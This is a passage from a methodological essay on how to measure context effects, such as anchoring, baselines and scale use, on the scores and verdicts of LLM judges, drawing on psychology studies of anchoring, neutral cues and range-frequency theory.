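The mean absolute shift is the average size of the change in each item's score, whether up or down. The flip rate is the share of items whose score changed. Li and colleagues used both to compare scores from a basic prompt with scores from altered ones. One alteration added a reference answer worth 5 points, the top mark. This changed almost the same share of GPT-4o's scores on two sets of answers, 45.5% and 45.6%, but the mean absolute shifts were 0.56 and 0.72. The scores that changed therefore moved by an average of 1.2 points in the first set and 1.6 in the second.

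Neither measure shows whether scores rose or fell on average. A mean absolute shift of 0.56 is compatible with an average rise of 0.56, an average fall of 0.56, or anything in between. Li and colleagues also counted how often the judge gave each mark. Those counts are enough to work out whether the average rose or fell, but not which answers' scores changed.

Unsigned measures also pick up random variation. If rerunning a judge changes a fifth of its scores by one point, its mean absolute shift will be 0.2 even for a context that has no effect. Running the baseline prompt twice shows how much of the measured shift is noise.

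Averages that keep the sign have the opposite weakness, since shifts in different directions cancel. Take two essays that each score 6 on their own:

| Essay | Alone | After the strong essay | After the weak essay | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7 | 5 | +1 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

H, L, C and S all average zero, although every score moved by a point. The mean absolute shift is 1 and the flip rate is 100%. Shifts on different items can therefore cancel out even when a result is split into C and S, so an unsigned measure is a useful check.

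Another possible summary is the size of H divided by the size of L, which shows whether high or low contexts have more influence. This ratio is 1 whenever the two shifts are equal in size, so it cannot distinguish between assimilation in both contexts (+1 and −1), contrast in both (−1 and +1), inflation in both (+1 and +1) and deflation in both (−1 and −1). It also doesn't show whether the shifts are 0.01 or 3.

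This ratio can mislead even when the signs are known. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, people estimated quantities, saw a number above or below their estimate, and then estimated again. Higher numbers moved their answers by 24.5% of the first estimate and lower numbers by 18.4%, a ratio of 1.33. The likely reason is that the possible answers ended at or near zero, which left less room to move down, so the ratio does not have to mean that people find high numbers more convincing.

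### Counting only the correct verdicts that turn wrong

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced the Bias Sensitivity Rate for judges that choose between two answers. They took pairs in which people had already picked the better answer, then added a cue that might lead a judge to prefer the worse one. Sometimes the cue was a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, and sometimes it was more attractive formatting. The formula is:

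Bias Sensitivity Rate = verdicts that were correct without the cue and wrong with it ÷ all verdicts that were correct without the cue

Zhou and colleagues restricted the measure to correct verdicts to keep out mistakes that a judge makes because it does not know the facts, rather than because of the cue. But this restriction also leaves out every verdict that turns from wrong to correct.

The judge DeepSeek-R1 lost more than twice as much accuracy as Kimi-K2-Instruct, although their rates of 11.8% and 12.4% make them look about equally easy to mislead. For DeepSeek-R1, 444 verdicts turned wrong and 222 turned correct, which lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 78.5%. For Kimi-K2-Instruct, 437 turned wrong and 340 turned correct, so its accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 78.2%.

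A judge that ignores the cue but varies from run to run also has a rate above zero, because some of its correct verdicts turn wrong by chance. About as many of its wrong verdicts turn correct. One of the reward models in the study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had a rate of 11.4%, with 288 verdicts turning wrong and 243 turning correct. Chance could plausibly explain that imbalance (p = .056). This check is possible because Zhou and colleagues published the flips in both directions.

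A low rate can even hide a reaction against the cue. In the same study, training Qwen2.5-7B on examples that contained such cues lowered its rate from 26.9% to 10.8%. The trained model's accuracy was 72.1% without the cues and 77.4% with them, so it must have corrected nearly half of its original mistakes once a cue appeared. A judge that ignored the cues would have stayed at about 72%. Since the cue usually favoured the worse answer, the judge could have gained accuracy by marking down whichever answer the cue favoured. Outside the benchmark, where good answers can also be well formatted or popular, that habit would lower its accuracy.

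These judges compared answers, so their verdicts cannot show inflation. For judges that accept or reject single answers, the same rate would not distinguish inflation from deflation. If a judge had correctly classified 100 good and 100 bad answers, the rate would be 10% whether it then rejected 20 of the good ones or accepted 20 of the bad ones.

### The anchoring index

Psychologists studying anchoring have had a way to separate the directions since 1995. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate a set of uncertain quantities without any anchor. Other participants judged whether each true value was above or below a given number, the anchor, and then made their own estimates. The anchors were the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's answers, so each was about equally unusual. The anchoring index is:

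(median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The ratio is 0 if the two groups give the same median and 1 if their medians are as far apart as the anchors. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports that the average in the 1995 study was 0.49, with slightly different effects for high and low anchors. Yasseri and Reher's own average was 0.61, among players of a mobile game who predicted things like flight times and share prices. The anchors in the game were mostly true and relevant facts, such as the longest recent flight, so players had good reason to use them.

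The top of the formula is H − L, measured with medians, and the baseline has dropped out again. The calibration group makes it possible to calculate a separate index for each anchor:

High index = (median after high anchor − calibration median) ÷ (high anchor − calibration median)

Low index = (median after low anchor − calibration median) ÷ (low anchor − calibration median)

Each side's index is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. The overall index is the average of the two, weighted by how far each anchor lies from the calibration median, so it can be positive even when one side's index is negative.

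In the opening example, the essays worth 9 and 1 can serve as anchors and the mean scores can stand in for medians. The overall index is then 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 for every baseline, but the separate indices vary widely.

| Baseline | High index | Low index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 7 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Each separate index is only as accurate as its baseline. Shan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, asked people how common these diseases were, using anchors of 30% and 5%. In a pilot without anchors, 27 people gave an average estimate of about 3%. Because many of them found the question hard, the researchers dropped the unanchored group from the main survey and used the official figure of about 15% as the baseline instead of that group's median.

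The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose people answer 8% after seeing the 5% anchor. If the baseline is 15%, the anchor lowered their answer and the low index is 0.7, but if the baseline is 3%, their answer rose and 5% was actually a high anchor. The baseline should be what people would have answered without the anchor, even though the official figure may be closer to the truth.

### Language models and the missing calibration group

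Some recent studies of language models use the index without a calibration group. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models 60 questions, such as how many fjords there are in Norway. Each model usually answered 100 times after a high anchor and 100 times after a low one, but never without an anchor. A few answers moved the opposite way from the anchors, so the researchers took the absolute value of the index. This turns an index of −0.5 into 0.5, which counts contrast as anchoring. GPT-4o's average of 0.34 therefore measures how far apart its answers were after high and low anchors, not how closely they followed the anchors.

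In a second test, Huang and colleagues did collect answers without an anchor. They asked questions such as how much a pelican weighs, either alone or after an irrelevant statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114. But they again averaged the absolute changes, so a model whose estimates rose after seeing 114 would get the same result as one whose estimates fell by the same amount.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured anchoring as a signed difference. He calculated six small models' expected answers from the probabilities they gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, then subtracted the answer under a low anchor from the answer under a high one. The sign separates net assimilation from net contrast, but the difference does not give H or L. In another part of the study, he removed the anchor from the prompt to measure its influence on those probabilities,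 and the outputs without the anchor could also provide an unanchored answer.

His overall score for each model combines the shift in answers with this second measure of influence. GPT-Neo-125M scored −1.95 even though its answers mostly rose with the higher anchor. A reader who saw only the negative score could easily take it as a sign of contrast.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), models answered each of 50 questions without an anchor, with an anchor 1.5 times the true value, and with an anchor equal to the true value divided by 1.5. The study's index uses only the two anchored answers. Comparing each of them with the unanchored answer would give the shift for each anchor without any more calls to the model.

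An index near zero also doesn't show that the anchors had no effect, because the index is zero whenever H equals L. If both anchors raise a model's estimate by 20, they have had a large effect and the index is still zero. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which calculated an index for 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, nevertheless interprets values near zero as no anchoring effect.

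A middling value can be just as misleading. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. It either recalled the answer or more or less repeated the anchor. Averaging the two results gives about 0.48, close to the human figure of 0.49, but people typically move partway toward an anchor, even when they know something about the question.

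### When one number is enough

A single number is often good enough for choosing a judge. The Bias Sensitivity Rates that Zhou and colleagues measured ran from 10.2% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a gap wide enough to prefer Claude-3.7-Sonnet without knowing the direction of the flips. When two judges are as close as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Instruct, the ranking depends too much on information the rate leaves out, such as that direction.

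An unsigned measure, such as the flip rate, is safer than S for checking whether context changed any scores. A flip rate of zero means that the context changed none of the scores in the test, but S can also be zero when upward and downward shifts cancel.

The difference between high and low contexts is also enough when only relative scores matter. Suppose a teacher wants only to rank a class's students, and half of their essays are judged after a strong essay and half after a weak one. If the common shift is the same for everyone, it does not affect the ranking, and following the strong essay gives an unfair advantage of 2S. If there is a pass mark, the common shift matters too. With a baseline of 7 and a pass mark of 6.5, an average essay passes when judged alone but fails after either the strong or the weak essay.

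The other argument for a single number is that it takes fewer calls to the judge. Scoring 1,000 essays ten times each with a high and a low context takes 20,000 calls, and a baseline adds 10,000. But one baseline can serve every context tested on the same essays with the same judge, as long as it is neutral for all of them. Five pairs of contexts then require eleven conditions instead of ten. If that is still too many calls, researchers can score a random sample of the essays without the context. Unless the baseline is close to one of the two context scores, a rough estimate of it will show whether the contexts inflated scores, deflated them or pulled them in opposite directions.

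## Choosing a neutral baseline

An experimenter measuring a baseline has to decide what the judge sees in place of the strong or weak essay. They can leave the space empty or fill it with something harmless, but either choice can affect the score. If one baseline prompt gives a mean score d points higher than another, switching to it lowers each of H, L and C by d. S stays the same, so two researchers with different baselines will agree about net assimilation or contrast, but may disagree about whether the contexts inflated the scores.

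The baseline scores below are for the essay that scored 7.5 after a strong essay and 6.5 after a weak one. They are invented to show how much can depend on the choice of baseline.

| What the judge sees before the essay | Baseline | H | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Unrelated filler of equal length | 6.4 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| An essay with its score left blank | 6.8 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
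| One strong and one weak essay | 7.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A middling essay | 7.2 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

S is +0.5 in every row, but the weak essay inflates the score by 0.5 points in the top row and deflates it by 0.7 points in the bottom row.

### Five candidates

Judging the essay with no context keeps the essay, the instructions and the scale the same. H and L then include the combined effect of a longer prompt, a second piece of work, and the quality of that work. A teacher deciding whether to grade a whole class in one conversation should use this baseline, because all three will be present there too. It is less useful for identifying which of the three moved the score.

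Unrelated filler of equal length, such as a page from an encyclopaedia, also holds length constant. If a longer prompt makes a judge half a point stricter, H and L are both half a point lower when measured against the no-context baseline than against filler. But filler changes the subject, and the judge may treat it as a mistake or as part of the work. It also contains no essay and no verdict, so H and L still include any effect of having graded something before.

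A context in the same format but without a value is closer to neutral. The judge might see an earlier essay with a blank score line or, as in the control prompt of Kapetanovic and colleagues, be told that an item is a revision without seeing its earlier score. H and L then mainly measure the value's effect. This works best when the value is a separate piece of text, like a score or a label. An ungraded essay still has a quality, and the judge may infer the missing grade. Skog and colleagues had this problem with their grey houses, which most participants assumed had an average footprint when none was stated. The blank itself can also affect scores. If the judge treats "score withheld" as a bad sign and gives the next item a lower score, both H and L come out too high.

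A balanced mix has one strong and one weak essay, or equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts. It keeps the format and includes real values, but it can remove the common shift by construction. If the effects of the two essays average, the baseline is (X + Y)/2, which gives H = S, L = −S and C = 0 however the essays changed the score. Order also matters, because a judge that gives more weight to the latest essay will treat a strong essay followed by a weak one as a low context. Averaging the results from both orders corrects for this.

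A single middling essay has the same form as the strong and weak contexts, but it is a neutral baseline only if it is about as good as the target. If the judge assimilates, a context essay worth 5 lowers the baseline of a target that scores 8 alone, which raises that target's H and L. The same context raises the baseline of a target that scores 3 alone, which lowers its H and L. Over a whole class, these errors may cancel in the mean even though H and L are wrong for nearly every student. The experimenter can avoid this by giving each target a context essay worth what the target scored alone, but that means running the no-context condition anyway.

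Two baselines are often better than one. Let B₀ be the score with no context and B₁ the score with a context in the same format but without a value. Then:

X − B₀ = (B₁ − B₀) + (X − B₁)

The left side is H measured against no context. On the right, the first part is the effect of the format, and the second is what the strong essay's value adds to it. The same split works for L.

### The argument over neutral cues

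Psychologists who study attention have argued about how to choose a neutral baseline since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, a cue points to the left or right of a screen, and then a target appears on one side. People respond faster when the cue pointed to the correct side. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, credits Michael Posner and his colleagues with the idea of adding a neutral cue that doesn't indicate a side. The benefit of a correct cue is how much faster people respond than with the neutral cue, and the cost of a wrong cue is how much slower they respond.

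Jonides and Mack (1984), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cost and Benefit*, objected that this subtraction works only if the neutral cue matches the others in everything but the information it gives. Often it also differs in other ways. It may be a weaker warning that the target is coming, quicker to read, or so repetitive that people stop noticing it. If such a difference slows people down, the benefit looks too large and the cost too small. Jonides and Mack advised researchers to omit the neutral condition where the question allowed it, and otherwise to match it carefully to the informative ones. *The meaning of baselines* (1995), a neuroscientist's commentary, likewise calls the neutral cue an appealing idea that is extremely difficult to define.

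Small mismatches between the neutral items and the others can change the measured benefit and cost. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word, which may name the same colour or a different one. *Disentangling Genuine Semantic Stroop Effects in Reading from Contingency Effects* reports a benefit of 39 milliseconds and a cost of 46 when the neutral words began like the colour words, and a benefit of 65 and a cost of 60 when they didn't.

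Removing the context is no safer. Smith and Ulrich (2023), in *The neutral condition in conflict tasks*, discuss an experiment in which people had to identify the middle letter in a row. Matching letters on either side should help and conflicting ones should hinder, but people were fastest when the letter stood alone, probably because a single letter makes a simpler display. Measured against that baseline, even matching letters slowed people down. Using an AI judge's no-context score as the baseline carries the same risk.

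The reply to Jonides and Mack is that without a baseline nobody can separate costs from benefits. *Statistical learning in visual search reflects distractor rarity, not only attentional suppression* (Kerzel, Balbiani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this. Students searched for an odd shape among eight while trying to ignore an oddly coloured one. The coloured shape slowed them by 50 milliseconds when it appeared in its usual place and by 139 milliseconds when it appeared elsewhere. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed such gaps to people learning to suppress the usual place.

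Kerzel and colleagues added a second group, who saw the coloured shape equally often in all eight places and were slowed by 99 milliseconds. Compared with this baseline, the shape slowed people 49 milliseconds less in its usual place and 40 milliseconds more in unusual places. Suppression accounted for only about half the gap between usual and unusual places, and the rest came from the surprise of a rare location. The baseline came from different people, but the two groups were almost equally fast when no coloured shape appeared (834 and 837 milliseconds), so a general difference in speed is unlikely to explain the result.

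When several baselines are available, the choice between them can affect whether a shift looks like inflation or deflation. Donohue, Appelbaum and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-Modal Stimulus Conflict*, had 15 people identify a spoken colour word while ignoring a written one, or the reverse. Matching words helped much more than conflicting words hurt when the baseline was a neutral word, such as "brown" when brown was not a possible answer, but the same responses would show mostly harm if the baseline were trials with no second word.

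Some models of these tasks imply that the neutral condition lies halfway between the other two. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a 2026 review, expresses this as a ratio of benefit to cost, which equals 1 at the midpoint, where C is zero in the notation used here. But when Smith and Ulrich collected published results, they found that neutral responses tended to be closer to the helpful condition than to the conflicting one. Averaging X and Y instead of measuring a baseline would therefore have overstated the benefit and understated the cost.

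Noise in the baseline also matters, because H and L share it. If the baseline is 0.3 points too low by chance, H, L and C are all 0.3 too high. *Adjustment of control in the numerical Stroop task* deals with this by randomly dividing the neutral trials into two groups, one for calculating the benefit and one for the cost. An experimenter could divide an AI judge's baseline runs the same way to test whether H and L vary together across essays. For S, keeping the runs together is better, because the baseline and its noise then cancel out.

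### A neutral message before the question

In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a user who reasons badly, for instance by being too optimistic about a deadline, makes a model reason badly too. They gave eight models the same scenarios after a user message that expressed one of nine cognitive biases, and compared the results with two baselines, one with no earlier message and one with a neutral message from the user. The models were making decisions rather than judging work, but the same design can be used for AI judges.

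In each condition, the model answered two versions of the scenario, one with neutral wording and one with wording meant to induce a bias. The bias score was the gap between the two answers, and Weerasekara and colleagues compared the scores' absolute sizes. They call the change from no message to a neutral one the presence effect, and the change from a neutral message to a biased one the content effect. The table shows the mean scores of four models (small discrepancies are due to rounding).

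| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message | Biased minus none | Biased minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 | +0.051 | −0.035 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 | −0.064 | +0.037 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 | 0.000 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 | +0.034 | +0.009 |

Llama-3.1-8B was more biased after biased messages than after no message, but less biased than after a neutral message. The same was true of four other models, although for one of them, Qwen-2.5-72B, the content effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was reversed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was less biased after biased messages than after no message, but more biased than after a neutral message.

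Weerasekara and colleagues are partly right that the third condition, a neutral message, supports causal claims that two conditions cannot. They chose which message each model received and kept the scenario the same, so the change of message caused the difference in scores, apart from any randomness in the models' answers. An experiment with two conditions can also show the effect of a biased message as a whole in this way. The neutral message is meant to isolate the effect of the bias itself, which it can do only if the neutral and biased messages are otherwise alike.

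The study doesn't establish that the biased and neutral messages are alike apart from the bias. One of its statistical methods assumes that, without the bias, both groups of answers would have followed the same course. The study treats this as satisfied "by construction" in the main text, because both conditions use the same scenario, but calls the assumption untestable in general in the appendix. Using the same scenario doesn't make the messages alike, since a biased message may also be longer, more emotional or more assertive than a neutral one.

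Weerasekara and colleagues did match messages on these features, but they matched messages expressing the bias under test with messages expressing some other bias. Both kinds were biased, so the comparison cannot rule out that style made biased messages differ from neutral ones.

Each scenario also had only one neutral message, which served as the baseline for all nine biases. Three AI models checked that the biased messages clearly expressed the intended bias, but that check doesn't show that the neutral messages were neutral. If the neutral messages raised bias scores, the presence effect would be too high and the content effect too low by the same amount. The two effects do have opposite signs in seven of the eight models, a pattern this error could produce. Averaging over hundreds of scenarios would largely remove the effect of accidental wording, but not the effect of a style shared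 by all the neutral messages.

The study also found that a message expressing the same bias as the scenario tested had no more influence than one expressing a different bias, which gives another reason for doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean content effects were −0.020 and −0.026, a difference well within chance (p = .79). The models may have been reacting to opinionated messages in general. Using several neutral messages per scenario, including some that are opinionated but express none of the nine biases, would help test this.

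### Filler that is not neutral

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested the effect of unrelated text. They took passages of up to 19 sentences from Wikipedia, altered one sentence in each, and asked seven models to score the similarity of the altered and original passages from 0 to 100. To alter the sentence, they added "not", changed a name, or swapped "and" and "or". The surrounding sentences came from the same article or from a random one.

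Unrelated sentences gave higher scores than the same number of related ones in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that this is because related text gives the altered sentence something to contradict. Denying that O'Hare is busier than Midway clashes with an article that describes O'Hare as an airline hub, but matters little in an article about the film *Goodfellas*. The scores rose most when the alteration was an added "not", which fits this explanation.

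If the explanation is right, though, we could equally say that related text deflated the scores or that unrelated text inflated them. The experiment compares only these two conditions, so it can't show which happened. A single sentence with no surrounding text would not work as a neutral baseline, because the alteration would then affect the whole passage and the score would be bound to be lower. Either way, an experimenter who used filler as a neutral substitute for related text could be off by almost ten points. The models had reason to read the surrounding sentences closely because they were part of the passages being compared. Filler that is separate from the target may have less influence.

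An experimenter cannot correct for unrelated filler text by subtracting a fixed amount, because its effect varies across models and across the score range. For passages with an added "not", filler raised the 10th percentile of Gemma 4's scores by 30 points, but raised scores from the 60th percentile upward by 5 points or less. The scores of the three GPT-5.6 models rose by 0 to 6 points throughout the range.

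Aksoy and colleagues also had Gemma 4 compare passages with exact copies of themselves. Under three of the four prompts they tried, the copies scored 100 in over 99% of comparisons. The fourth prompt had the model break each passage into short factual statements, which a program then compared, and the copies averaged only 58. This test is a simple way to detect a procedure that lowers scores without reason, but it cannot reveal inflation because 100 is already the maximum score.

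### A shift is not an error

Even a perfect neutral baseline B is only the score the judge gives when no context pushes it up or down, so it can differ from T, the score the essay deserves. The judge's error is B − T without context and B − T + H under the high context, where H is the shift caused by that context.

Suppose a lenient judge gives 7 to an essay that deserves 6. A context that deflates the score by 0.8 reduces the error from 1 to 0.2, while one that deflates it by 2.5 leaves the score 1.5 points too low. A shift makes the score more accurate if it is in the opposite direction to the judge's original error and less than twice as large. When the context has nothing to do with the essay, such an improvement is luck, because the same deflation of 0.8 would lower a correct score of 6 to 5.2.

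Informative context should change a score when the judge would otherwise get it wrong. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) treat a failure to respond to such context as the fault in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They asked 13 AI judges whether requests to a chatbot were safe. One set of 194 requests used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know about. The judges saw each request alone, with an explanation of the unfamiliar term, or with an explanation meant for a different request.

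Correct explanations raised the judges' F1 score, which reflects both missed unsafe requests and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. Irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop. In a second set, of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, even correct explanations did not consistently help. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges already knew the local terms.

A stable F1 score doesn't show that an irrelevant explanation is a good neutral baseline, because verdicts that turn right can offset others that turn wrong. Alloula and colleagues therefore also counted changed verdicts. The judges that changed their verdicts most often after relevant explanations tended to do so after irrelevant ones too. Like any flip rate, this count includes random variation and doesn't show whether the judges became stricter or more lenient.

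In another experiment, Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy. Under one new version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%. They changed more than twice as many when the prompt called the categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety, so misunderstanding the policies cannot be the main reason they changed too few. A check for unwanted influence would have counted this small shift as a strength, even though it was an error.

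The two experiments also differ in whether the added context changes the correct verdict. Explaining a slang word only makes the correct verdict easier to reach, so the same human labels work with and without the explanation. A new policy changes which verdict is correct, so each policy needs its own labels. Another student's essay normally shouldn't affect the mark an essay deserves or the mark it gets, unless the teacher is grading on a curve.

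Evaluating the effect of context therefore requires both a neutral condition, to measure the shift, and known quality or human consensus, to measure the error. Quality is known when a problem has a checkable answer or when the experimenter has planted a mistake in the work. Otherwise, several people have to judge the item. They should have any information that properly bears on it, but they should not see the earlier essays or scores whose influence is being tested, because context shifts human ratings too, as it did for the clinicians in the study by Yeates and colleagues.

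## A changed opinion or a changed use of the scale

With a neutral baseline, an experimenter can show that a strong essay lowered the next essay's score from 6 to 5. The judge's opinion of the second essay may have fallen, perhaps because the strong essay drew attention to what the second one lacks. Or its opinion may be the same, but an essay now has to be better to get a 6. An AI judge's "opinion" here means only whatever the model computes about the essay that would also affect its other answers about it.

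A student who needed a 6 to pass fails whether the judge has changed its opinion or its use of the scale, but the remedies differ. If only its use of the scale has changed, the same conversion applies to every essay judged in that context, so the ranking within the class is still right and a teacher can rescale the marks. If its opinion has changed, its written comments and its choices between essays may have changed too, and rescaling won't fix those.

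### The same word for different amounts

Most rating scales use words such as "good", or numbers that such words define, and people adjust the meaning of these words to fit what they are describing. Biernat and Danaher (2011), in *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains*, cite a study in which people guessed that men described as "tall" were almost 8 inches taller than women described the same way.

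Monica Biernat, Melvin Manis and Thomas Nelson proposed the shifting standards model in 1991. In this model, people judge members of a stereotyped group against what they expect of that group. If they expect less of women as leaders, a woman needs to achieve less to count as a "good" leader. In *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments* (1994), Biernat and Manis tested the model in four studies of stereotypes about competence, verbal ability and athletic ability. Standards shifted less when people answered in objective units, which mean the same whoever is being judged.

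Changing the units can even reverse the direction of an effect. In a 1997 experiment by Biernat and Kobrynowicz, people rated a woman a better chief of staff than a man on a subjective scale (contrast with the stereotype), but when asked for objective estimates, they expected the man to score higher on tests of job skills (assimilation to the stereotype).

Biernat and Danaher kept the words fixed and asked what amount people thought they stood for. They had 26 women and 20 men write an email as president of a student organisation. Everyone received the same lukewarm reply, supposedly from a member, which called the email neither the best nor the worst the member had seen. Women and men found the reply equally positive, with an average of 3.24 out of 7. They then estimated the letter grade and prize money, from $25 to $125, that the member would have given them. On a scale from 1 to 5 that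 combined the two estimates, the women averaged 1.96 and the men 2.58. The women also thought the member had held them to lower standards.

This experiment had no group without feedback, so the women might have given lower estimates anyway. A second experiment, with 59 Black and White students, included such a group. The feedback was a sheet of marks for an essay, mostly 2s and 3s on a scale from 1 (inadequate) to 7 (outstanding). Black students took these marks to mean a worse grade and percentage than White students did, so people's interpretations of a number from 1 to 7 can vary as much as their interpretations of a word.

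But not all contrast comes from flexible language. Campbell, Lewis and Hunt (1958) asked people to judge the pitch of sounds in terms meant to have a fixed meaning outside the experiment. People still judged sounds to be lower after hearing higher ones. Objective units can also fail to prevent bias when people work from memory. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again* reports that the way values cluster in a set biases people's recall of those values.

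A shifting standard isn't always a fault either. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) gives the example of judging second graders and college students by different standards. An AI judge that gives a nine-year-old's story 8 out of 10 may be doing what the teacher wants, as long as everyone who reads the mark knows which standard it uses.

### Range-frequency theory

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he developed from 1963 onwards, describes how people convert impressions into ratings. It assumes a compromise between two habits. People give equal parts of the scale to equal parts of the range of quality, and they also try to use each part of the scale equally often. For a set of items with a fixed best and worst, Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, use a formula equivalent to this:

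rating = b + a × [w × F + (1 − w) × s]

Here, s is the item's perceived position between the worst item (0) and the best (1), and F is the proportion of items that seem worse than it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much F counts. The constants a and b convert the result to the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a is 10 and b is 0.

Suppose an essay seems halfway between the worst and best essays in its class, so s = 0.5, and let w = 0.5. The worst essay is equally good in every class below, and so is the best, but the others differ. Here F is a proportion of the ten other essays.

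| Class | Essays that seem worse | F | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 10 × (0.40 + 0.25) | 6.5 |
| Evenly spread | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 10 × (0.25 + 0.25) | 5.0 |
| Mostly strong | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 10 × (0.10 + 0.25) | 3.5 |

With the evenly spread class as the baseline, H is −1.5 and L is +1.5, so the directional shift S is −1.5. This is clear contrast, yet s is 0.5 in every row, so the essay itself seems no different. The rating would also fall if one extraordinary essay changed the range by doubling the distance between the worst and the best. Then s would drop to 0.25, although the essay being rated seemed no worse in itself.

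Mellers and Birnbaum tested the theory with 160 students, who rated imaginary classmates from 1 to 9 based on one or two exam scores. Most of the scores were low in one class and high in the other. Forty classmates with two exam scores appeared in both classes, and they got higher ratings in the low-scoring class.

To check whether the impressions behind the ratings had changed, Mellers and Birnbaum assumed that people add up their impressions of the two exams. A better second exam should then raise the overall impression by the same amount whatever the first score was. In the weak class, it raised the ratings less when the first score was higher, while in the strong class it raised them more. Mellers and Birnbaum rescaled the ratings in each class to make these increases equal, and from this estimated how good each exam score had seemed. The estimates were nearly identical in the two classes,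 which suggests that the class had changed only how people converted their impressions into ratings. The range-frequency formula fitted that conversion with a correlation of .998.

The method estimates the spacing between impressions but not their overall level. If every classmate had seemed better by the same amount in the weak class, the estimates would not have changed. So the experiment is evidence against uneven changes of opinion but cannot exclude a uniform one.

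Mellers and Birnbaum also describe experiments in which more than the use of the scale changed. When people judged how fair lecturers' salaries were given the lecturers' merit, the other salaries affected how large each salary seemed. When people estimated the value of used cars, taking a seller's point of view instead of a buyer's changed the order of their estimates. A change in how people use a scale can stretch, squeeze or move the scores, but it cannot reorder the items, so a changed ranking is good evidence of a changed opinion.

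Range-frequency theory applies to ratings of a set of items. An AI judge that sees each essay in a separate prompt has no set to spread its scores across, so the theory should matter most when one prompt or conversation contains many items.

### Ceilings and floors

Even when a judge uses the scale consistently, the limits of the scale can distort a comparison between upward and downward shifts. An essay that scores 9 out of 10 can rise by only one point but can fall by many.

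The same problem affects verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts an answer in 90% of runs, so the odds of acceptance are 9 to 1. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Pushing the judge up one logit raises the odds to about 24 to 1, or 96% acceptance, and pushing it down one logit lowers them to about 3.3 to 1, or 77%. The two pushes are equal in logits, but the fall of 13 percentage points is more than twice the rise of 6.

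| Acceptance at baseline | One logit up | One logit down | H | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 4% | +13.2 | −6.1 | +3.6 |
| 50% | 73% | 27% | +23.1 | −23.1 | 0 |
| 90% | 96% | 77% | +6.1 | −13.2 | −3.6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97.3% | +0.6 | −1.7 | −0.5 |

At 90%, the split into C and S shows a common deflation of 3.6 points that comes entirely from the shape of the scale. At 10%, the same pushes seem to produce a common inflation of 3.6 points. The size of the effect is also misleading, since a researcher who compared a judge at 50% with one at 99% might conclude that context hardly affects the one at 99%.

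A score near either end of the scale has little room to move further toward that end. Testing targets that score near the middle avoids most of this problem. If context still shifts their scores in only one direction, something other than lack of room must explain it.

### Ordered-logistic models

When the targets have to include very good or very bad items, researchers can use an ordered-logistic model. It treats each rating as the visible result of a position on an unbounded line. Cut-points divide the line into sections, one for each rating, and random variation moves the position a little from one judgment to the next. For a target at position m, the probability of a rating of k or lower is:

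P(rating ≤ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m − cut-point k))

The context shifts the target's position, m, up or down by some number of logits. On a five-point scale with cut-points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a target at position 4 gets a mean rating of 4.68. Moving it up one logit raises the mean by 0.18, to 4.86, and moving it down one logit lowers the mean by 0.32, to 4.36. A model fitted to enough ratings would still estimate both shifts in m as one logit. With only two possible ratings, the model becomes ordinary logistic regression.

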